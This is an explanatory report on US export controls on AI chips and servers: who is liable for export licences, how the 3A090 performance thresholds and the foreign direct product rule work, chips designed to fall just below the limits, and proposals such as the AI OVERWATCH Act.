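# Export Controls on Advanced AI Hardware and the Licensing of Server Assemblers and Exporters

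## How AI servers are made, sold and licensed for export

Export controls on AI hardware are laws that require firms to get government permission before sending certain chips, or computers containing them, to particular countries or buyers. These chips are accelerators, processors such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models at high speed. An AI server is a computer or rack that contains accelerators. The United States has the widest controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has run since October 2022. In its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says its reason is that enough computing power can train models that help a rival state develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, or spread disinformation.

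Two questions about this system remain open: whether advanced AI hardware should have its own high-risk legal category, and whether the firms that build and export it should need certification, an official finding that they meet set conditions. The answers depend a good deal on how the trade works now and which firm the law holds responsible at each stage.

### From chip design to data centre

NVIDIA, the best-known designer of accelerators, owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names its suppliers. Foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, each of which carries many processors. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. A packaging process called CoWoS then joins processor and memory closely enough for data to pass between them at very high speed. Some foundries do this packaging themselves. Outside companies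 that package and test chips on contract are called outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), and they do not build servers.

Assemblers build the servers. NVIDIA's contractors include Hon Hai Precision Industry (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese. One design in NVIDIA's Blackwell line puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single liquid-cooled system. NVIDIA also sells smaller modules and subsystems, which other firms build into their own machines. Some of these assemblers, called original equipment manufacturers, sell under their own brand. Others, called original design manufacturers or ODMs, build to order for a cloud company or another brand. Any of them may supply data centres through distributors and system integrators.

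A chip designer's sales records are therefore a poor guide to where its chips end up. NVIDIA's direct customers include board makers, distributors and ODMs, which sell to others. NVIDIA estimates in its *Segment Information* that 76 per cent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. To trace the other 24 per cent, and any server that changed hands again, a regulator would have to ask the assembler or the distributor.

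The owner and the exporter of the goods can be different firms. For shipments that leave the United States, the exporter under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* is the "U.S. principal party in interest", roughly the American party that gains most from the sale. That firm must work out whether it needs a licence and obtain one. Hiring a freight forwarder does not in itself shift the responsibility. The one exception is when a foreign buyer that arranges the shipment accepts the licensing duty in writing, which makes its agent in the United States the exporter.

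Most accelerators start their journey in Asia, so this rule often has nothing to bite on. US law calls a shipment from one foreign country to another a reexport, and the firm that makes it carries the duty to get US permission if the goods need it. The same firm may also need a licence from its own government, since compliance with US rules discharges no duty under foreign law. Contracts vary, but the usual pattern looks like this:

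| Stage | Usual owner of the goods | Firm responsible when they cross a border |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The foundry, until it delivers the wafers to the designer | The foundry, if it ships them abroad |
| Packaging company | The designer | The packaging company, if it ships the chips abroad |
| Assembler building to order | The customer, or the assembler if it bought the parts | Whichever of them sends the server abroad |
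| Assembler with its own brand | The assembler | The assembler |
| Distributor or reseller | The distributor | The distributor, on each sale out of the country |
| Data-centre operator | The operator, or a company that leases it the equipment | The operator, if it moves or resells the hardware |

The last row is a simplification, because many people who use accelerators don't own them but rent time on a machine in someone else's data centre. A customer can rent a machine on another continent without any hardware crossing a border. For years the licensing rules dealt mainly with hardware. The rule that BIS brought into force in November 2026 is mainly about remote use.

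### The steps of a dual-use licence

Accelerators are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The US regulates such goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a sequence of steps for exporters to follow. Suppose a Taiwanese assembler has an order for a rack of accelerators from a Malaysian data-centre company.

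The assembler first checks whether the EAR apply to the rack, which they do for reasons explained below. It then looks for the rack on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers chips above set performance levels, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Goods that fit no entry are labelled EAR99, and many of them can be exported almost anywhere without a licence.

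The exporter next checks the destination. For most goods, a chart lists countries against reasons for control, and a cross in the box means the sale needs a licence. But advanced chips have their own list of destinations, which includes Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them), Macau, and other states such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. In November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion, which is the movement of goods to a person, place or use that the law or the licence does not allow. The Malaysian order therefore needs a licence, though the same order would probably not have needed one a month earlier.

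The buyer's identity can matter more than its location. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and most sales to them need a licence, even if the goods are EAR99. Accelerator sales also need a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or elsewhere in Group D:5, or in Macau. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026 guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note. The rule applies wherever the buyer is, so it covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany. The exporter must also consider what the buyer will do with the goods, because some end uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, have their own licence requirement.

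A sale that needs a licence may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet published conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy already set for that kind of case: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a judgement on the individual facts. This policy often decides the outcome. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that its H20, a chip within the published limits, now needed a licence for export to China. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

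An exporter's duties continue after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells foreign holders in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* that an American-made item stays under the EAR however many times it changes hands. A sale between two companies inside one foreign country, a "transfer (in-country)", can also need a licence. No one may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) stresses that this last prohibition has no limit of place or time and can cover a company that only services a diverted server. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign offender or cut off its access to US exports. Losing that access would usually be the more serious threat to a firm whose business depends on building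 machines around American-designed chips.

### How US law reaches a server made in Taiwan

A TSMC-made accelerator in a Taiwanese rack may never have been in the United States. Two doctrines can bring such goods under American law.

The older and simpler test is based on American content. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product generally falls under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations under the tightest embargoes. This test works for a foreign machine full of American components, but it works badly for a chip from a Taiwanese foundry, which may contain hardly any American components even though it was made with American design software and factory equipment.

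The foreign direct product rule covers that case because it depends on how a firm made the goods, regardless of where the parts came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* states the general principle that an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. The version for AI hardware has a product test and a destination test.

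To meet the product test, an item must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry. It must also be either the direct product of listed US technology or software, or made in a plant outside the United States where the whole plant or a "major component" of it is the direct product of listed US technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine made directly from listed US technology is enough for the plant's controlled chips to meet the test. A leading-edge foundry would find it very hard to operate without any such machines.

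The destination test now covers "any location worldwide". The November 2024 text covered only goods bound for the restricted country groups and goods for companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent in Group D:5 or Macau. An accelerator shipped from Taiwan to an ordinary French company is subject to the EAR but can be sent there without a licence. It has much the same legal standing as an American-made chip, however, and the French company needs US permission to sell it to a broker in Vietnam.

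Washington relies on this rule because there is no shared international control. States usually agree such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which some forty of them set up in 1996 to maintain common lists of arms and dual-use goods. The members change the lists by consensus, and each then writes them into its own law and decides its own licences. Much of the Commerce Control List began in Wassenaar or in similar groups for nuclear, chemical and missile technology, but the United States introduced the 3A090 controls alone. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, which makes consensus on a measure aimed at China hard to imagine. Neither Taiwan nor China belongs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI training and names Wassenaar as a precedent, along with the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes.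 Wassenaar is weaker than those regimes, since it has no inspectors and does not require any member to refuse a sale.

### Licensing a shipment, registering a firm, certifying a firm

An export licence allows particular goods to go to particular recipients. In February 2026 the US government granted NVIDIA a licence to export small amounts of the H200, an accelerator more powerful than the H20, to specific customers in China. The chips must first pass through an inspection in the United States, which exposes them to a 25 per cent import tariff. When NVIDIA published its annual report, it had earned nothing from sales under this licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

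Registration puts a firm on an official list but does not by itself authorise any export or reexport. For example, a company that has never filed electronically with BIS must first register for a Company Identification Number, which only allows it to submit an application for a reexport licence.

Certification involves a judgement about the firm, and the result changes what the firm may do or how easily it may do it. The nearest American example concerns chip companies. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip leaving a foundry or OSAT is a controlled data-centre accelerator, and one way to overcome the presumption is to have an approved chip designer or packaging company involved. To get on the approved list, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explains in a rule of April 2026, a company must apply, and a government body called the End-User Review Committee must accept it. The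 list is for designers and packagers. It has no place for the firms that build servers. (BIS also publishes a "model certification", which is something else: a voluntary letter in which a supplier tells its customer that the foreign direct product rule may apply to the goods.)

The difference matters in practice because, under a licensing system, BIS examines only the sales that need a licence. An assembler that ships only to countries outside the restricted list might sell thousands of accelerators without BIS reviewing its customer checks or records. Certification would subject the firm itself to scrutiny, but a firm with good procedures can still be deceived by a dishonest buyer.

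### US controls since 2022

The first broad rule, issued on 7 October 2022, controlled advanced chips and supplies for supercomputers and chip factories, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October 2023 BIS closed gaps by revising the performance limits, adding dozens of countries and extending the controls to Chinese-owned firms anywhere, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions for close allies and national caps for many other countries. Most companies had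 until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The earlier controls stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on China, moving H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among the conditions in the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported a draft rule that would have required American permission for virtually all accelerator exports, to any country. Fudan University describes its tiers, which ran from a light procedure for orders of under 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips to government-level assurances for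 more than 200,000. The administration withdrew the draft by 13 March. The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS required licences for hardware bound for data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, added the five countries with diversion risks, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule while keeping the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

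## Choosing which hardware to control

Each American rule since 2022 applies to a defined set of chips, and BIS uses numerical thresholds to distinguish accelerators from ordinary processors such as those in laptops. ECCN 3A090 covers graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic and custom-built circuits alike if their computing performance is high enough. The thresholds determine which sales need a licence, and a certification scheme would probably use them to determine which firms need a certificate. Chip designers can also work out from them how powerful a chip they can sell without a licence, and NVIDIA has more than once designed a product to fit within the limits.

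### Measuring a chip

Most of the work in training or running an AI model consists of one operation, repeated an enormous number of times. The chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, D = A × B + C, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can do this. The definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

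TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates a second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. Multiplying by it accounts for precision, so 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800. An exporter adds up the result for every processing unit on the chip.

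A chip usually runs at a different speed for each bit length, and the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. Makers' datasheets often also include speeds for "sparse" data, where the chip saves time by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the speed on dense data, so an exporter who copies the sparse figure can end up with double the true TPP.

BIS added a companion measure, performance density, in October 2023:

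Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that leading-edge chips use. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained at the time that, with a TPP limit alone, a buyer could get round the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The H100, an NVIDIA accelerator launched in 2022, shows how a density limit helps. It has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density, TPP divided by area, is 19.4. If a designer cut it into four, each piece would have a TPP below 4,000 but the same density. The designer would have to cut it into ten to get each piece below a TPP of 1,600, the level below which 3A090 does not control processors.

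| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips. BIS meant .b for weaker ones that a developer with enough money could still use to train large models. Neither paragraph covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP is at least 4,800. These figures are as BIS published them in February 2025. National Law Review (2026) lists the November 2026 rule's changes to licence terms and foundry duties, none of which alters these figures.

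### From the chip to the server

ECCN 4A090 extends the control from chips to the machines that contain them. Its main paragraph, as BIS wrote it in 2023, applies to any computer, circuit assembly or component containing at least one chip that reaches the 3A090.a limit. The entry therefore covers a circuit board with one H100, a desktop computer with one H100, and a rack with 72 newer accelerators.

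Some servers already fall under another entry on the control list. A server with strong encryption, for example, may fall under 5A002, the entry for information-security equipment. In October 2022 BIS covered such cases with a catch-all phrase for anything elsewhere on the list that met the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. Companies objected that this was burdensome and might be impossible for many exporters to apply, so in 2023 BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine entries. The encrypted server, if it contains H100s, is classified as 5A002.z, and the exporter can tell from the code that the AI rules apply.

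The codes also help companies further down the supply chain identify controlled parts. An exporter of ".z" goods must put the code at the start of the description in its US export filing, and commercial invoices must show 3A090, 4A090 and most of the ".z" codes. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced these requirements partly because foreign manufacturers had asked for clearer labels on what they were buying. An assembler in Taiwan that receives such an invoice would struggle to argue later that it did not know what the parts were. Under the worldwide foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to US rules remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, National Law Review notes.

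### Classifying real products

NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on dense 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit rating, about 1,979 trillion, gives nearly the same TPP. The 32-bit rating for ordinary calculation, about 67 trillion, gives only 2,144, but exporters must use the highest value. The H100 falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, by The Vanguard USA (2026), cites a TechCrunch estimate that roughly agrees with this figure. It equates 12 million TPP, the level at which the November 2026 rule restricts data centres, with about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 TPP each.

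A server with eight H100s has a combined TPP of 126,592, but its classification does not depend on that total. Because at least one chip inside it meets the limit, the server falls under 4A090, or under a ".z" paragraph if it already belongs to one of the nine other entries.

NVIDIA's B200, a newer data-centre chip from the Blackwell line, reaches about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 36,000, and it also falls under 3A090.a. So does the RTX 4090, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched in 2022. Its units for AI arithmetic reach about 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,280. Since that is above 4,800, the exemption for products outside the data centre does not apply. The speed that reviewers usually quote, about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second, would give a TPP of roughly 2,640, well under the limit.

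Cards marketed for gaming are easier to export to China. A licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing lets an exporter send them if it notifies BIS in advance and BIS raises no objection within 25 days. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a cannot use that exception.

The table applies the same arithmetic to several products, using the makers' own ratings.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under 3A090 |
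|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | .a |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | .a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Not needed | 6,000 | .a |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Not needed | 8,000 | .a |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below both paragraphs |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,280 | 8.7 | 1,008 | .a, but eligible for the exception |
| NVIDIA RTX 4080 | 195 | 3,120 | 8.2 | 717 | Exempt as a gaming card |

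### Chips built to miss the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached 4,800 on the arithmetic measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA stayed below the second threshold by slowing the connections between chips. Its A800 was an A100, the company's previous flagship, with the links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and its H800 was an H100 with the links cut from 900 to 400. Each was as fast at AI arithmetic as the chip it replaced, and both were legal to sell to China for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

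The 2023 revision closed that gap by dropping the connection test, according to Mondaq, which left the A800 and H800 above the arithmetic limit. NVIDIA then designed the H20 for the new numbers. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where paragraph .b begins to cover low-density chips. A chip below 2,400 still needs a density under 3.2 to stay uncontrolled, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of silicon if its TPP is just under 2,400. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with most of its computing power switched off, and is close to the fastest chip possible from that die without reaching a limit. NVIDIA took the same approach with a gaming card, the RTX 4090 D, which it released for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

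None of this broke the law, because the rules allowed chips below the published limit. A company with a large Chinese market has every reason to sell chips just under it. The limit on arithmetic speed was also a poor measure of the H20's usefulness. When a trained model generates text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's stored values from memory, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. The April 2025 letter about the H20 took account of this. NVIDIA told investors that the licence requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two.

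### Arithmetic, memory and the January 2026 limits

BIS has since written memory into a public rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to send chips from the United States to China or Macau gets case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, if the chip meets two technical limits:

- a TPP below 21,000
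- a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second

DRAM is a chip's working memory, and DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and that memory. BIS's definition covers both high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in the same package as the processor, and ordinary graphics memory outside the package. If a chip reaches some of its memory through a connection to other equipment, the exporter may exclude that memory's bandwidth only by counting it as "interconnect bandwidth", the total speed of the chip's connections to the outside. A designer therefore can't avoid having memory bandwidth counted by attaching the memory in an unusual way.

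The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Both fall under its limits, though the MI325X is only 88 points below the TPP limit. The B200 far exceeds both limits. A tariff proclamation issued the next day drew even tighter boundaries. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the 25 per cent tariff applies to chips in either of two bands: a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, or a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The H200 is in the lower band and the MI325X is in the upper one. The bands are so narrow that they effectively single out particular products, and a chip with a TPP of 19,000 would fall between them.

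The January rule sets no limit on connection speed for the easier review, though applicants must report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the chip's peak power use. An H200 keeps the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links that NVIDIA had to cut for the H800, and fast links matter a good deal when thousands of chips train one model together.

The January rule has a better way of verifying chip specifications than 3A090, which relies on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. For sales to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity. The applicant must also explain any change to the specifications since the model's launch. These requirements should make it harder to ship a chip that exceeds its stated specifications.

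A regulator that wants to slow both the training and the use of AI models needs to limit both arithmetic and memory. The January rule takes a sound approach by giving easier treatment only to chips that stay within both limits. But the main limits in 3A090 still depend only on arithmetic and die area, and an H20 would fall below them today.

### Chip or whole server

Older computer controls are based on the performance of the whole machine. Entry 4A003 covers digital computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraFLOPS across their processors, and some boards that would combine processors into a machine above that limit. According to *CustomsMobile*'s copy of the regulations from August 2026, licence applications for computers must still state the adjusted peak performance. This measure suits scientific computing because it counts 64-bit arithmetic, but AI work mostly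 uses 16 bits or fewer, and a single H100 rates only around 30 weighted teraFLOPS.

An advantage of counting the whole server's performance is that the control can cover a group of weaker chips. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100, yet a server that contains them stays outside 4A090 because no single chip reaches the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the pooling of lower-performance chips among the problems that export controls assume can be detected but provide no way to detect.

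But servers are hard to measure, because the same 72 accelerators can leave a factory as one rack or as nine machines of eight, and the buyer can connect them either way. A limit for each server would push assemblers towards smaller machines. Chips are much harder to divide, few companies design them, and the designer's classification of a chip serves every later buyer. Totals are probably better counted at the building where the hardware runs, as the November 2026 rule does with its limit of 12 million TPP for remote access by Chinese and certain other companies.

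A rule that depends on the chip also leaves the rest of the server mostly uncontrolled. Cases, power supplies, cooling equipment and motherboards contain no accelerator, so 4A090 does not cover them when an assembler ships them separately, although other entries might. A buyer who can't get a licence can legally import a nearly complete server and then needs only to get the accelerators elsewhere. Adding every case and power supply to the control list would cover a huge amount of ordinary trade for little benefit. It makes more sense to treat an order for accelerator servers without accelerators as a reason to ask questions.

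Memory is the exception because BIS controls it as a separate part. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its package. Without this control, a Chinese designer could buy memory stacks and attach them to its own processor. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor in a chip whose main function is processing, paragraph .c no longer applies and the processor's own limits take over.

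### The gaming exemption

The exemption for chips outside the data centre depends partly on how the maker describes its product. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of 3,120 and a density of 8.2. A data-centre chip with those numbers would fall under 3A090.a, but as a gaming card the 4080 needs no licence under that entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer products as ordinary chips improved. There is a good case for this approach because gaming cards sell in large numbers through ordinary shops, and licensing each sale would overwhelm the agency.

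The exemption is weak when someone puts the cards in a server. Under a note to 3A090, an exempt chip does not bring the computer containing it under 4A090. Eight RTX 4080s have a combined TPP of nearly 25,000, yet an assembler could argue that a machine full of them is an ordinary computer. It is unclear from the text whether the cards could lose their exemption if the assembler advertised the machine for data centres. In late 2023 the trade press reported that Chinese workshops were stripping the chips from RTX 4090 cards and mounting them on slimmer boards for AI servers.

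Still, these machines are poor substitutes for proper accelerators. The cards have 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 in an H100, and lack the fast links that large training runs need, so they are more useful for running small models. The exemption seems a reasonable compromise as long as it excludes chips above a hard limit on raw performance, because changing a label costs a maker far less than changing a chip. For an assembler, the sensible test would be how its machine is built and sold, regardless of how the card was labeled.

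### Fixed numbers or regular review

The 4,800 limit dates from October 2022, when it was just below the 4,992 of NVIDIA's A100, launched in 2020. The B200 now exceeds it more than sevenfold. A fixed limit lets companies plan ahead and means that two officials will classify the same chip in the same way. As chips improve, though, it covers products further and further from the frontier. If the aim is to keep China below a certain amount of computing power, an old limit works better with time, because chips that can be exported without a license stay weak while the needs of advanced models grow. If the aim is only to keep American companies a generation or two ahead, the limit has to rise.

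The January 2026 policy follows the second aim. In announcing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". BIS has also changed its measure of computing performance before. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a count of millions of theoretical operations a second with adjusted peak performance, after the Wassenaar members agreed to the change in December 2005. The European Union faces a similar problem with its AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that the computing power behind leading models has doubled about every six months, while the Act allows the threshold to be updated but has no formula for doing so.

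One part of 3A090 does have a timetable for raising its limit. Foundries and packaging companies often can't verify a customer's TPP, so BIS gave them a simpler test based on transistor count, which they can estimate from die area and the manufacturing process. A packaged chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can avoid the presumption that it is a controlled accelerator. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed this route for designers in countries that need a licence, but announcing increases in advance would work for other limits too.

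Advance notice of a tighter limit gives buyers time to stock up. When companies asked for longer notice after the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. The agency can act faster by writing to a single company, as it did about Nvidia's H20 chip, but other designers cannot see the letter and have to guess the new limit.

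The A800 and H800 were on the Chinese market for about a year before BIS revised its limits, and the H20 was there a little longer before BIS restricted it by letter. A yearly review would have been too slow to stop any of them. BIS might do better to schedule increases in the limits well ahead and make reductions take effect at once. To learn of chips like the H20 before they ship, it could also require designers to notify it before selling any data-centre chip that comes within, say, a fifth of a limit.

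## Deciding whether AI hardware needs its own legal category

The thresholds in 3A090 separate accelerators from ordinary processors, but they do not determine what kind of law should govern the chips above them. A government has roughly three choices. It can put accelerators on its general dual-use list alongside machine tools and encryption equipment, as the United States does now. It can pass a statute for accelerators alone, with its own definition and licensing terms. Or it can treat them as military goods, which in the United States would mean the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons.

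Suppose an American company sells accelerators to a data centre in France. Under today's dual-use rules the sale needs no licence, and only some resales do. Under ITAR the seller would need a State Department licence, and the buyer would need the department's consent before reselling the chips or sharing their technical details. A French firm that built one of the chips into its own rack would bring the whole rack under ITAR, because ITAR sets no minimum share of American content. American chip manufacturers would also have to register with the State Department, even if they exported nothing. Legislators could make a dedicated statute as lenient as the dual-use rules or as strict as ITAR.

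| | Dual-use entry | Dedicated statute | Military goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the hardware | BIS, by rule | Congress, which can let officials update the numbers | The State Department, unless Congress fixes the definition |
| Who decides on licences | BIS, with other departments | Whichever agency Congress names | The State Department |
| Sale to a buyer in France | Usually no licence | Depends on the statute | Licence |
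| Sale to a buyer in China | Case by case up to the H200, presumption of denial above it | Depends on the statute, up to a flat ban | Denial as standing policy |
| Role of Congress in a single sale | None | Whatever the statute provides | Advance notice of large sales, with time to object |
| How to reverse the choice | A new BIS rule | A new act of Congress | A new rule, or an act of Congress if a statute fixed the choice |

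### How separate accelerators already are

3A090 and 4A090 already work much like a separate legal category, although they are formally just two entries among hundreds. Controlled machine tools are not subject to anything like the rules that apply to accelerators. Accelerators have their own list of destinations, a rule that covers Chinese-owned companies in any country, a worldwide foreign direct product rule and special labels for servers classified under other entries. Foundries must presume that certain chips are accelerators. Since January 2026, H200 shipments to China have also needed a laboratory test in the United States and have counted towards a volume cap.

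The entries lack permanence, and BIS has changed course several times since January 2025. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, under the looser China policy of January 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. If they were all H200s, they would fill more than 1,100 data centres to the 12 million TPP limit that BIS set in November for remote access. None had shipped by May, and NVIDIA has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

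The public learned of these approvals on 19 November, when the chair of a House committee released the licensing records. The dual-use rules had not required BIS to show Congress individual licences beforehand. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes export control under this arrangement as an "executive bargaining chip". The phrase fairly describes the H200 decision, which came with a 25 per cent payment to the government.

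### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The most developed proposal for a statutory category is the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a bill that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced in December. It would add a section on AI chips to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's powers, so the Commerce Department would continue to issue the licences.

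The bill's definition of a "covered integrated circuit" includes anything classified under 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry. It also includes any chip that meets a set of fixed thresholds, which repeat those of 3A090 and use the method of calculating TPP in force on 15 December 2025. BIS could therefore not release a chip from the statute by raising the limits in its own list. The bill also covers any chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes a second of DRAM bandwidth, a test that 3A090 lacks. This would include the H20, which has 4,000 gigabytes a second and which NVIDIA designed to stay just below the limits in 3A090.

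Any sale to a company that is in a "country of concern", or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there, would need a licence. These countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. BIS could not issue a general licence covering many sales at once. Existing licences would end, and BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports.

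After that, BIS would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each application at least 30 days before approving it, with the quantity, end user and licence conditions. Officials would also have to certify that the sale would not leave American buyers short of chips or erode the American lead in installed computing power, and that verifiable safeguards ensured the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It is hard to see how an official could honestly sign that last certification for a large Chinese technology company. China can compel its companies to help its security services, and the bill would make BIS explain how the licence conditions deal with such laws. The chips approved by May included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's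 list of Chinese military companies.

### Comparison with arms sales

During the 30 days, Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes this as the oversight process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The bill borrows its Senate procedure from the 1976 arms export law, which prevents a committee from blocking a resolution by not acting on it and limits debate so that a simple majority can pass it.

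Notices of arms sales cover sales above set dollar values to any country, including allies, and the president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The chip review would cover only countries of concern but would apply to every licence, however small, and the House text contains no emergency exception.

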